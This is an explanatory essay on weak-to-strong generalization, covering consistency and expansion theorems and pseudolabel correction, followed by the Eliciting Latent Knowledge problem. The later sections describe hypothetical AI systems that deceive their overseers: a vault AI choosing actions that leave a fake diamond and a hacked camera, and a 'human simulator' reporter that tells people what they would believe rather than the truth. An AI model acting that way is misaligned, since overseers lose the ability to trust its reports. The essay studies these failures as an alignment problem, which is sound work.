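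The student is right about both programs in 50 of the 150 pairs and about only one program in each of the other 100. It is right about everything else. It therefore makes 100 mistakes, an error rate of 10%, and its answer changes within 100 of the 500 pairs, or 20%. The student is far more accurate than its labels, but it is as inconsistent as a student with its error rate can be. It is also less consistent than its supervisor, whose labels never change within a pair. So pseudolabel correction doesn't strictly require the student to be consistent, or to be more consistent than its supervisor.

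The inequality does imply that a student that beats its labels, and so has an error rate below α, changes its answer on fewer than 2α + I(y) of the pairs. With 30% of labels wrong, this limit is at least 60%. That rules out almost no students, since even one that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would change its answer on only 50% of pairs. For the reviewer who is wrong 12% of the time, the limit is 24% plus I(y), which is low enough to rule out some students.

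The example contains no crossing pairs, because the two labels in a pair are either both right or both wrong. The student therefore can't have corrected its supervisor by carrying answers over from correctly labelled neighbours. It must have got the right answers some other way, and pretraining is an obvious candidate. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a task with an easy part specific to that task and a hard part shared with many others. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. A student that already knows the hard part from pretraining can learn the easy part from the supervisor's labels and keep what it knew.

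### Theories of correction without neighbours

A theorem's assumptions are enough for its conclusion, but other assumptions may be enough too. Any theory of correction must include a reason the student doesn't simply copy its supervisor. In the expansion theorems, that reason is consistency. In other theories, it is the length of training, a penalty on large coefficients, or a shortage of pseudolabels. Most of these other theories concern regression, where answers are numbers and the error is the average squared distance from the truth.

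**Early stopping.** *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu et al., 2025) studies two-layer networks in which the first layer is random and fixed, and only the second is trained. The supervisor has few units and learns from unlimited true answers, so all its errors come from its small size. The student has many more units and learns only from the supervisor's outputs.

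Training copies some components of the supervisor's function faster than others. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses the same set-up with an infinitely wide student. By time t, this student has copied a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of each component, where ψ is how fast it learns that component. Suppose the truth lies in a component with ψ = 1 and one of the supervisor's errors lies in a component with ψ = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has copied 99% of the truth and 5% of the error. At t = 500, it has copied 99% of the error as well. Without early stopping, the student ends up with exactly the supervisor's error rate.

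Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit on the gain. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the supervisor's. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 might produce a student with an error of 0.01, but a supervisor with an error of 0.9 can't produce one with an error below 0.81. Oliveira and Paquette find that a well-chosen stopping time achieves this quadratic improvement, up to a constant factor, when the target is a single component of a particular kind. Their result for the networks themselves depends on an assumption about random features, which they support with simulations. With several components, the student may not improve this much, because the best stopping time for one component may be wrong for another.

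Early stopping can also help when the answers are yes or no. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), Oh, Song and Yun study inputs that contain easy signals, hard signals or both, much like the easy and hard patterns of Shin and colleagues. Their supervisor is a linear network that has to guess when an input contains only hard signals. They prove that, when data is abundant, a nonlinear student can get almost every new input right while still disagreeing with a fair share of its pseudolabels. In their experiments, training until the student fitted all the labels brought its error back close to the supervisor's. The proof requires enough inputs with both kinds of signal, as does the bound of Shin and colleagues. But Shin and colleagues assume consistency in order to carry the correct answers across neighbours. Oh and colleagues follow the student's weights through training instead, so their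 proof can explain correction on similar data without assuming consistency.

**Differences in regularisation.** Ridge regression fits a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. If the penalty is too small, the model fits the noise in its training answers. Moniri and Hassani show that a student can compensate for a supervisor that used too small a penalty. Suppose the squares of the true coefficients sum to 1, and noise gives the supervisor an expected squared error of 0.5. If the student shrinks all the supervisor's coefficients by a third, the shrinkage adds an error of 0.11 but reduces the error from noise to 0.22, so the student's total error is 0.33 instead of 0.5.

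If the supervisor's penalty was optimal or too large, a student that uses an ordinary ridge penalty can't do better than the supervisor. But a student that penalises some coefficients more than others can beat even an optimally tuned supervisor if its penalties suit the task better. Moniri and Hassani suggest that a better architecture or better pretraining could give a student this advantage.

However, an improvement in squared error needn't correct any yes-or-no answers. With plentiful pseudolabels, the ordinary penalty in this model shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion, which leaves the sign of each output unchanged. If a positive output means "correct" and a negative one means "incorrect", the student gives the same answers as its supervisor. This part of the theory shows that a student can improve without any assumption about neighbours, but it isn't evidence about pseudolabel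 correction in classification. Unequal penalties or early stopping can change the answers.

**A shortage of pseudolabels.** In the linear model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, the student and supervisor differ only in their training data. Both are trained by choosing the smallest coefficients that fit all the training answers exactly, with no penalty or early stopping. If the model has 400 coefficients, 400 pseudolabels determine all of them, and the student is an exact copy of the supervisor. With fewer pseudolabels, the student keeps only part of the supervisor's solution, and choosing the smallest coefficients sets the rest to zero.

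The part that survives is weighted towards the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the truth is strong relative to the supervisor's noise in those directions, the student can lose more of the noise than of the truth. In one simulation with 400 coefficients and a supervisor trained on 200 noisy examples, students began to outperform the supervisor at about 17 pseudolabels. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, truth and noise shrink alike and the student can't improve. Zeinalpour and Najafi also analyse students and supervisors with separate sets of random features, and in that case the student needs more features than the supervisor. The result that the student need not differ from the supervisor therefore holds only when both use the same features.

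These models are all much simpler than a language model, and they don't establish which mechanism operates in one. More than one may operate. In the analysis of Oliveira and Paquette, for instance, the components that the student learns last also vary most rapidly from one input to the next. A student that stops early leaves them out, so its answers probably change less between nearby inputs than its supervisor's do. Consistency would then be a by-product of the correction, and a correlation between accuracy and consistency across students wouldn't show that consistency made them accurate.

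### How much consistency a given accuracy requires

How consistent a student must be depends on the error rate it has to reach, and the requirement is strict only when that rate is low. If neighbours have the same distribution as inputs, a student whose error rate is at most ε can change its answer on at most 2ε + I(y) of the pairs, where I(y) is the fraction of pairs in which the true answer changes. Suppose renaming changes the true answer in 0.5% of pairs. A student that only has to match the reviewer's 12% error rate may then be inconsistent on up to 24.5% of pairs, but one with an error rate of 1% may be inconsistent on no more than 2.5%.

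Training a student to be more consistent lowers the minimum error that the inequality implies, but the actual error can stay the same. Burns and colleagues tried a paraphrase-consistency penalty and saw no gain, which is compatible with this.

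## Why consistency does not pick out the intended concept

Consistency only requires a student to give an input and its neighbours the same answer, so a wrong answer can meet that requirement as well as a right one.

### Ten paraphrases of one question

Suppose the reviewer answers the same yes-or-no question about a program in ten different wordings. The true answer is the same for all ten, but the reviewer's labels differ. A perfectly consistent student has to give one answer to all ten wordings, and it fits the labels best by giving the more common one. If seven of the labels are right, the student gets all ten right and corrects the reviewer's three mistakes. If three are right, the student gets all ten wrong, including the three that the reviewer got right.

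Which of these happens depends on why the reviewer makes mistakes. If every mistake is a slip, and each label has an independent 12% chance of being a slip, fewer than 1 in 250 groups of ten contain five or more wrong labels. A consistent student then answers nearly every group correctly. But if all ten versions contain the same misleading comment and the reviewer believes it, nearly all ten labels are wrong, and a consistent student gets all ten wrong, including any that the reviewer labeled correctly by a slip.

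There are 2^1,000 ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If these are 100 questions in ten wordings each, only 2^100 ways are perfectly consistent, so consistency rules out almost all of them. The truth is among those that remain, but so is every other rule that gives the same answer to all ten wordings of a question, including the reviewer's belief h if the misleading comments survive the rewording. Since these rules are all equally consistent, a student trained for fit and consistency will choose among them by how well they fit the labels.

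### A thousand questions

Suppose the reviewer's settled belief is wrong on 15 of the 100 questions, however they are worded, and so on 150 of the 1,000 inputs. Slips then flip one label in every group of ten.

In each of the 85 groups where the belief is right, nine labels are right and one is wrong. In each of the other 15 groups, nine labels are wrong and one is right by accident. That makes 85 + 135 = 220 wrong labels out of 1,000, so 78% of the labels are correct.

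| | The labels | Student that learns h | Student that learns y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Agreement with the labels | 100% | 90% | 78% |
| Inputs with a paraphrase that gets a different answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Performance gap recovered | 0 | 0.32 | 1 |

The student that learns h overturns all 100 slips. In 85 cases this corrects a wrong label, and in 15 it replaces a label that was right by accident. The net gain is 70 correct answers, which closes 7 of the 22 percentage points between the labels and the truth. As in the earlier example with 1,000 programs, the student does correct pseudolabels, but towards the reviewer's belief.

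A consistency penalty treats the two students alike, and the fit to the labels favours h by 12 percentage points.

More labels of the same kind wouldn't help. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) separate the same two kinds of mistake in a regression model. A noisy supervisor follows the right rule but adds random errors, while a biased supervisor follows a somewhat wrong rule. A student that fits a noisy supervisor's outputs is right on average, though it needs more data than it would with true answers. For a biased supervisor, they prove a lower limit on the student's expected error that doesn't shrink as the data grows. Pulling the student back towards its pretrained state doesn't remove this limit, because the pretrained model has a bias of its own.

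To illustrate this, they told a weaker model, Falcon 7B, to answer questions in the style of a pirate, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its answers, which contained many factual errors. The original GPT-3.5 could list words that rhyme with "instruct", but the fine-tuned one replied in pirate style without giving any rhymes. This is a single answer, but it shows how a student can pick up a supervisor's weakness along with the intended style, even on a task it used to do better.

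### Where the theorems' assumptions fail

This doesn't contradict the correction theorems, because their assumptions fail or give only a weak bound in cases like these. Lang and colleagues require expansion from a set consisting of the correctly labelled inputs at which some possible student is both right and robust. The following argument isn't in their paper, but it uses only their definitions. Suppose one possible student copies the reviewer's labels exactly.

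1. Take any correctly labelled program at which the copying student is robust. By the definition of robustness, the student gives all its neighbours the same answer, so the reviewer gave them all the same label.
2. Consider a neighbour with the same true answer. The program's label is right, and the neighbour has the same label and the same true answer, so the neighbour's label is right as well.
3. The set of all such programs therefore has no wrongly labelled neighbours with the same true answer. Its expansion towards the wrongly labelled programs is zero.

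The theorem requires a positive expansion factor for every such set containing more than a fraction q of the correctly labelled inputs. If training could produce the copying student, the theorem can apply only if that student is robust on at most a fraction q of those inputs. With 12% of labels wrong, q must be below 57%, so for more than 43% of the programs the reviewer labels correctly, the reviewer would have to give a different verdict on at least one neighbouring program. Average-case robustness doesn't avoid the problem, because robust expansion can leave out the few neighbours whose labels differ.

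Lang and colleagues describe their assumptions as an attempt to capture what stops a student from fitting its teacher exactly. Their keyword rule for film reviews is a favourable case because paraphrasing can reverse its output. Paraphrasing is much less likely to reverse the judgement of a reviewer who believes a comment.

In the example with 1,000 questions, an exact copy of the labels does no harm to the theorem. Every group contains a slip, so the copy isn't robust anywhere. The problem is the student that learns h. It is right and robust on 765 of the 780 correctly labelled inputs, or 98.1%. The only wrongly labelled neighbours of these inputs are the 85 slips in the same groups, which are 38.6% of the 220 wrong labels. The expansion factor c can therefore be at most 0.386 ÷ 0.981, or 0.394, however well the sets of other students expand. (This assumes that the shares are the same in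 both true classes.)

With c = 0.394, the tighter version of the theorem gives an error bound of 15% for a perfectly consistent student that disagrees with 10% of the labels. The student that learns h has exactly this error rate, so the bound holds and couldn't be tighter for this student. The theorem guarantees that this student corrects the slips. The student that learns y disagrees with 22% of the labels, so its bound is 30%, which is higher than the error rate of the labels themselves. Anyone who used these bounds to choose between the two students would therefore choose the one that learned h, the reviewer's belief.

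### How inconsistent the supervisor must be

The older theorem leads to a similar conclusion by another route. The lemma of Wei and colleagues implied that a reviewer who is wrong on 12% of programs must be inconsistent on at least 9.6% of them. In general, a student that copies the labels has D(f) = 0 and Err(f) = α, so the lemma becomes

α ≤ 2c/(c − 1) × R(f) − α

and solving for R(f) gives

R(f) ≥ α(c − 1)/c

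This consequence follows from Wei and colleagues' lemma, though they don't state it. If 20% of the labels are wrong and the data expands by a factor of 4, the supervisor must be inconsistent on at least 15% of inputs. Since the theorem requires an expansion factor c above 3, the supervisor's inconsistency rate must exceed two thirds of its error rate.

It might seem that a company could test this by showing the reviewer reworded programs. Slips would make that test misleading. In the example with 1,000 questions, every input has a paraphrase with a different label, so the labels are inconsistent on 100% of inputs and pass easily. But the lemma holds for any supervisor with few enough mistakes, including an imaginary one who never slips and whose labels are exactly h. If β is the share of inputs on which the belief is wrong, and κ is the share on which it is inconsistent, then

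κ ≥ β(c − 1)/c

With β = 15% and c = 4, the belief would have to be inconsistent on at least 11.25% of inputs. In the example it is never inconsistent, so the data can't expand as the theorem requires.

The company would therefore have to test the reviewer's settled belief, for instance by having the reviewer judge each version several times and taking the most common verdict. Even then, a sample of rewordings may miss the one that changes the verdict, so the measured rate is only a lower limit on κ. A high rate would not establish expansion either, because the inconsistency might occur on programs unrelated to the mistakes.

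### The same proof with h in place of y

The proof by Wei and colleagues uses only four facts about y: y divides the inputs into classes, neighbours rarely belong to different classes, the classes expand, and the labels disagree with y on less than a third of each class. It does not use the fact that y is the true concept.

Another concept with these properties can therefore take its place. Replace y with h throughout, so that a class consists of all the inputs on which the reviewer would believe the same thing. The label error is then the slip rate of 10%, because a label disagrees with h only where the reviewer slipped. The inconsistency of the true answers, μ, becomes κ. If the classes defined by h expand by a factor c, the student that minimises the objective differs from h on at most

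2/(c − 1) × 10% + 2c/(c − 1) × κ

of inputs. For c = 4 and κ = 0 this is 6.7%. The proof now shows that the student ends up close to the reviewer's belief.

The 1,000 questions don't quite satisfy these assumptions, because a whole group of ten has no neighbours outside itself and so can't expand. But Wei and colleagues also prove a more general version, in which only sets of mislabelled inputs have to expand. Every such set above a chosen size must have more correctly labelled neighbours in its class than it has members.

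If we replace y with h, the mislabelled inputs are the slips, and each slip has nine neighbours whose labels agree with h. The condition holds for sets of every size, so the theorem implies that a perfectly consistent student that disagrees with at most 10% of the labels must agree with h on every question.

When we apply the theorem to y itself, the nine wrong labels in a group where the belief is wrong have only one correctly labelled neighbour between them. The condition holds only for sets of more than 150 mislabelled inputs. The theorem implies only that the same student is wrong on at most 18% of questions. Both conclusions are correct, since the student reports h and is wrong on 15%, but the one about h is far more precise.

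Could the stronger assumptions hold for y and h at once? Solving the inequality for β gives

β ≤ c/(c − 1) × κ

which is less than 1.5κ when c is above 3. If the classes defined by y expand enough for the theorem, and the reviewer's belief is inconsistent on only 0.5% of inputs, then y and h can differ on less than 0.75% of inputs. The two concepts must nearly coincide. To assume expansion for y is therefore to assume that there is no consistent concept that comes as close to y as the labels do and still differs from it on many inputs. That may be true of cats and dogs in photographs, where small changes to a picture can link one cat to most others. It is much less plausible for a reviewer who is reliably fooled by a certain kind of comment.

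Data without true answers can't show whether y or h is the truth. If every answer in h were true, and the reviewer's only errors were the 10% of slips, then the inputs, the labels, both students' answers and their inconsistency rates would be the same as in the original example. Only the accuracies would differ, at 100% for the first student and 85% for the second.

Li and Cai prove a result of this kind for linear students and squared error. They point out that adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from the supervisor's errors leaves the supervisor's outputs unchanged. Their example has two possible truths, with the same inputs, supervisors and students. Training a student on one of the supervisors raises the squared error from 3.25 to 4.25 if the first truth is correct, but lowers it from 11.25 to 8.25 if the second is. A method that uses no true answers can't distinguish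 the two cases, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so in at least one of them it must be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps.

One possible solution is to use the concepts the student already has. Somerstep and colleagues put some of the weakly labelled examples into the strong model's prompt, generate new answers with it, and fine-tune it on those answers instead of the weak labels. In their theory, the model infers from the examples which of its existing concepts the labels are meant to convey, and this can recover the right concept even from a biased supervisor. But they assume that the supervisor's flawed rule resembles none of the model's concepts except the right one. This assumption fails if the model also has a concept of what the reviewer would believe. The inference gives the most weight to the concept that best fits the labels, which is h in the example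 with 1,000 questions.

### How large a consistency penalty the truth needs

The reviewer's belief may change under some rewordings, and a consistency penalty then has something to work with. Consider a student that minimises D(f) + λ × R(f), where λ is the weight of the penalty. In the example with 1,000 questions, reporting the truth costs 0.22, the share of labels it contradicts. Reporting h costs 0.10 + λκ. The truth has the lower cost only if

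λκ > 0.12

More generally, if slips flip a share s of the labels independently of whether the belief is right, the threshold is β(1 − 2s). Eliminating the slips would therefore raise the threshold from 0.12 to 0.15. Label accuracy would rise from 78% to 85%, but the truth would be at a greater disadvantage to h.

The objective of Wei and colleagues corresponds to λ = 2c/(c + 1), apart from a constant factor and the subtracted α. When c = 4, λ is 1.6, so the truth wins if the belief is inconsistent on more than 7.5% of inputs. Expansion by a factor of 4 would be enough, since it would force the belief to be inconsistent on at least 11.25%, as calculated above. The same calculation for any c shows that λκ is at least 2(c − 1)/(c + 1) × β. At c = 3 this equals β, the threshold for a reviewer who never slips. The requirement that c exceed 3 is therefore the condition under which the truth is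 guaranteed to beat such a reviewer's belief.

A large λ can make up for a small κ if the belief is sometimes inconsistent. For a belief that is inconsistent on 1% of inputs, λ has to be above 12. No value of λ is large enough if the belief is never inconsistent.

A large penalty can also favor h over the truth. If rewording changes the true answer on a share μ of inputs, the truth is penalized too, and the condition becomes λ(κ − μ) > 0.12. For example, if a renaming tool occasionally reuses a name and breaks the code without the reviewer noticing, the true answer changes but the reviewer's belief doesn't. If this is the main source of inconsistency, κ is smaller than μ, and every increase in λ increases h's advantage over y.

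A real student also doesn't have to follow one concept on every question. It may follow the truth on questions where the reviewer's belief changes with the wording, and follow the reviewer's belief on the rest. With groups of ten paraphrases, fitting the labels under a strict consistency requirement produces this mixture, provided the reviewer's belief is right for most wordings of each question where it changes. The student's average inconsistency and average accuracy could then both look good, while its remaining mistakes would be concentrated on the questions where the reviewer is most reliably fooled.

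### What an improvement over the labels shows

One objection is that we should not expect a student trained only on the reviewer's labels to be more accurate than those labels unless it has found the truth. Random departures from the labels would mostly make it less accurate, so on this view, if it improves, something must be guiding it towards the right answers.

As the example with 1,000 questions shows, the student can be guided by the reviewer's belief, h, and it can still improve greatly on its labels. Suppose slips flip 30% of the labels and h is wrong on only 5% of inputs. The labels are then 68% correct and a student that learns h is 95% correct, so it recovers 0.84 of the performance gap without correcting any of the belief's errors. To show that a student has gone beyond h, one would have to compare it with the reviewer's careful judgement instead of the labels.

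The objection is stronger when the supervisor is a model, as in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. A fixed model gives the same prediction each time it is run on the same input, so it makes no slips in the ordinary sense. A student that outperforms it must have corrected mistakes that the supervisor would repeat. But those mistakes may still depend on how the input is worded. Replacing each label with the supervisor's most common label across all paraphrases of the input would produce a consistent rule that could well be more accurate than the original labels. This rule would still be wrong wherever the most common label is wrong, and a student could learn it instead of the truth.

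Burns and colleagues also collected more direct evidence by measuring how often students agree with their supervisors. With ordinary fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy on language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and for all model sizes. This is a bad sign because if a student agrees with 90% of the labels and only 78% are right, at least 12% of its answers must match a wrong label. In the example with 1,000 questions, the student that learns h matches a wrong label on 13.5%. So these students improved on their labels but also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes.

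In a few settings, the confidence loss instead brought the student's agreement with the labels below its accuracy. Burns and colleagues conclude that these students fit the true concept better than the labels they learned from. This is encouraging, but a student that learns h can produce the same pattern. If slips flip 30% of the labels and h is wrong on 15% of inputs, that student agrees with 70% of the labels and is right on 85% of inputs.

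Li and Cai give an identity, which they credit to Charikar and colleagues, for measuring a student's improvement over its supervisor exactly without any true answers. It applies to a linear student that can represent the truth and that keeps whatever part of the supervisor's outputs it can represent. For such a student, the reduction in squared error equals the average squared difference between its outputs and the supervisor's. This difference does not measure the error that remains, which is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. A difference of 0.1 could mean that the error fell from 0.1 to zero or from 0.5 to 0.4. If the student can represent the supervisor's belief as well as the truth, its remaining error includes the whole gap between the two.

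## Predicting what a human supervisor would believe

If a student can represent both the truth and its supervisor's belief, it matters a lot which one it learns. The worry that it might learn the supervisor's belief is older than the weak-to-strong experiments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it has worked out about the world when people can't check its answers, using a vault as their main example.

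### The vault and the two reporters

An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch through a camera but can't operate the machinery. The system's predictor model takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure picks actions whose predicted video looks good.

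Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep a thief out, while another lets the thief in and leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal. Both videos show a diamond, so the search may pick either sequence. Yet the predictor's calculations have to reflect the difference, because it uses what happens in the room to predict what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses but doesn't output. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the model to report it.

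An obvious first attempt is to attach a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?". The developers train it on cases people can judge with confidence. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter also answers correctly when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

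To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables together with the probabilities that link them. The person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two quite different reporters could then pass the training:

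- The **direct translator** finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into the person's terms.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then works out what a person would conclude from them.

In the training cases, people can tell what happened, so their conclusions are correct. The direct translator and the human simulator therefore give the same answers and have the same training loss. They differ only when the evidence would fool a person. If the fake diamond is good enough, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". If people make even one mistake in the training data, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

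For the code reviewer, a human simulator is a student that reports h, "the reviewer would believe that the program is correct".

Better labels help, but they can also change which person the reporter simulates. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then supplies the true answers. The camera software has 100 weaknesses. The operator exploits one, and the observer checks three others and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 gets it right. Even that second reporter would miss an attack that relies on physics no person understands. Christiano and colleagues raise the same objection to having AI assistants teach people more about the world, because a reporter could simulate the better-informed person too.

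### How the belief behaves when the input changes

A person's belief about a program depends on what they think the program does, so a paraphrase usually doesn't change it. The belief is also consistent under negation, since a reviewer who would answer "yes" to "Is this program correct?" would answer "no" to "Is this program incorrect?". Facts the person can't see don't affect the belief. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds with identical observations. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator gives the same answers in both.

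A cruder shortcut is less stable. Suppose careful programmers write long comments, so the rule "long comments mean a correct program" fits most of the reviewer's labels. The table compares this rule with the truth and with the reviewer's belief.

| Change | Truth | Reviewer's belief | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the variables | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| Say the same in fewer words | Same answer | Same answer | May change |
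| Ask whether the program is incorrect | Reverses | Reverses | Still "yes" for long comments |
| Add a bug that the reviewer would miss | Changes to "incorrect" | Same answer | Same answer |
| Delete a misleading comment | Same answer | May change | May change |

Shortening the comments can reveal that a student has learned the length rule, even if nobody knows whether the program works. The first three changes affect the truth and the reviewer's belief in the same way. Only the last two can distinguish them, and making those changes requires knowing something the reviewer missed. A consistency requirement can therefore rule out the length rule without ruling out h, as the previous section showed formally.

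A confident tone may make real reviewers more willing to approve a program. A consistency penalty counts against the part of their belief that comes from tone, but not the part that rests on what the program and its comments mean.

### Ignorance, deception and disagreement

Defining the supervisor's belief as a settled verdict works for the reviewer who trusts a false comment, but other cases are harder.

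Suppose a reviewer knows that they can't follow a piece of encryption code. If the form allows "unsure", that is their settled answer, and it survives rewording. If the form allows only yes or no and the reviewer guesses, two copies of the same program may get different labels, and there is no settled verdict for a student to learn. The company might also tell reviewers to reject whatever they don't understand. The labels are then consistent again, but they reflect company policy instead of a belief about the code. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only those answers that a person is confident are wrong, which leaves training silent about much of what the student should say here. (Some proposals for telling the two concepts apart use very hard questions for this reason.)

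A confidently deceived reviewer has a settled belief, but that belief depends on what they see and how long they look. Someone who reads only the sorting program and its comments approves it. The same person would reject it after running it on the list 3, 1, 3 and getting 1, 3, 3 back. "What the reviewer would believe" is therefore a family of concepts, one for each amount of information and effort. A student trained on the labels of hurried reviewers might learn what they would conclude with more time. It would then make fewer mistakes than they do, but would still make the ones that extra time doesn't fix.

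Several supervisors may not share a single belief for the student to predict. Suppose three reviewers each label a random third of the programs, and a certain kind of comment fools two of them. About two thirds of the labels on programs with that kind of comment are then wrong. A student that can't tell who labelled which program, and gives the same answer for all programs with such comments, fits the labels best by being wrong every time. If the comment fools only one reviewer, the same student fits the labels best by being right every time. In both cases it learns what the majority would believe. If each file contains the reviewer's name, the student could instead learn each reviewer's beliefs and use the name to choose between them, but changing the name would reveal this.

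A majority can also hold contradictory views even when each member's views are consistent. Suppose a program is correct only if it sorts the list and removes duplicates. Reviewer A thinks it does both, B thinks it only sorts, and C thinks it only removes duplicates. Two of the three think it sorts, and two think it removes duplicates, but two think it is incorrect. The majority's answers stay the same when a question is paraphrased and reverse when it is negated, yet they contradict one another. A check that compares answers to related questions could therefore catch a student that reports the majority's belief, even though each reviewer's own answers would pass the check.

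Christiano and colleagues recommend collecting data from people who may make different mistakes. For practical use, they also suggest training many varied reporters and treating an action as suspicious if any of them reports tampering. Both measures help against mistakes that only some people make, but if a deception fools everyone, all the labels are wrong in the same way.

### What salience means

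The two concepts fit a careful supervisor's labels almost equally well, so which one a model learns may depend on which is easier for it to learn. Burns and colleagues call a concept salient when the model already represents it in a way that is easy to draw out. They examined salience in several ways but did not settle on a measure.

One is prompting. On seven language tasks, they compared fine-tuning with prompts containing five correctly answered examples. For the largest models, prompting was competitive on many of the tasks, which suggests that this knowledge is fairly easy to reach.

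A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads an answer from a model's internal activations without changing the model. When trained on true labels, probes averaged 72% accuracy on a selection of language tasks, compared with 82% for fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the weak supervisor's faulty labels before training a probe on true labels, which raised the probe's accuracy to 78%. Fine-tuning on the faulty labels had therefore made the true answers easier to read from the activations.

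They also tried to make a concept more salient. Before training a reward model on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without showing it which replies people preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20%, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.

These measures can disagree, because a model might answer a question well when prompted even if no linear probe can find the answer in its final activations. Burns and colleagues list how to define salience well as an open question. Their probe experiment measures how easily one can read off the true answer, but a comparison with h requires the same measurement for h. Fine-tuning on weak labels may have made the supervisor's answers easier to read off too, possibly by more than the true answers. And if h agrees with y on 95% of inputs, a probe for one will score well on the other, so researchers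 would need to compare them on the remaining 5%.

### Why training might favour the belief

Whenever the supervisor makes systematic mistakes, as in the example with 1,000 questions, a reporter that predicts the supervisor's beliefs fits the labels better than the direct translator does. Christiano and colleagues think training could still produce the direct translator if something else favours it, since that advantage should outweigh a small number of errors. For instance, if 10,000 examples are enough to teach the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be tolerable. To reduce errors to that level, they suggest training an AI critic to point out how a person might be wrong, and rechecking examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter. This plan is reasonable for a very careful dataset, but the code reviewer is fooled on 8% of programs, which is far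 above the tolerable rate.

A second reason is that language models learn from human writing. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may easily learn to imitate a human supervisor. Burns and colleagues call this imitation saliency and list it as a reason their experiments, which used small models as supervisors, may be too optimistic. The same concern applies to the vault. If the predictor already models the people around it, the reporter can reuse that part of the predictor instead of learning human psychology from scratch.

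It is less clear how far this carries over to a particular supervisor. A model trained on human text has learned from many people, including programmers who would spot the bug. To report h, it has to predict what one reviewer, or one kind of reviewer, would miss. Pretraining may teach it a lot about how people get fooled without necessarily making "what this reviewer would believe" the first concept it uses.

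### Why training might favour the truth

Knowing the truth helps a model with more than answering the supervisor. A model that writes working code needs to keep track of what code does, but it needs a model of the reviewer only to predict reviewers. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would simply translate what the predictor has worked out. Burns and colleagues mention a related hypothesis by John Wentworth, that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions" that are easier to elicit.

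Some experiments support this. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though larger students have more capacity to copy them. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best point, identified using true answers, gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. The students seem to have learned much of the intended task early and more of the supervisor's errors later.

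However, the result about size could mean that larger models find the truth more salient, or that they find the mistakes of small models strange and hard to imitate. Only the first explanation would be reassuring about human supervisors. The pretraining data also probably contained questions similar to the tasks, with good human answers. On such questions a competent person would write the truth, so high accuracy can't show whether the model found the truth salient or only what such a person would write.

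The remaining reason to expect a truthful reporter is that simulating a person takes extra work. The human simulator has to represent how people reason and then run that reasoning for each question, while the direct translator can look up information the predictor already contains. Developers could try to exploit this by penalising reporters that are complex or slow.

### Replies to penalties on complexity and computation

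A complexity penalty favours the reporter with the shorter description. A human simulator must include a whole model of human reasoning, but the size of that model doesn't depend on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues argue that the direct translator may need a longer description as the predictor becomes larger and less like human thought. For a sufficiently unfamiliar predictor, the human simulator would be simpler.

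They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to fixed rules. Imagine a predictor that tracks every cell, and people who see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block. People infer moving and flickering objects from changes in these counts. To say where an object is, the direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that forms it. The human simulator only needs a description of how objects behave in human terms, such as "moves diagonally at speed 1". As objects grow to include more cells, the translator's description grows in proportion, while the simulator's grows more slowly.

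A penalty on computation has a similar problem. Suppose simulating a person takes a million steps per question, and translation takes one step for every thousand variables in the predictor. Translation takes fewer steps than simulation if the predictor has fewer than a billion variables. At 10 trillion variables, translation takes 10 billion steps, or 10,000 times as many as simulation.

The penalty could still work if the training questions forced the human simulator to do very difficult reasoning. Some difficult questions wouldn't help because neither reporter could answer them, such as what a well-encrypted message says. But Christiano and colleagues concede that their reply is weaker here than elsewhere, and that someone might find a dataset on which translation reliably takes less computation.

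A variant penalises the reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late, because the human simulator needs the finished video, whereas the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is. But the predictor can sometimes work out what a person will believe before it works out where the diamond is. Suppose a thief rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still undecided. A reporter under pressure to answer early could say at that point that the diamond is safe.

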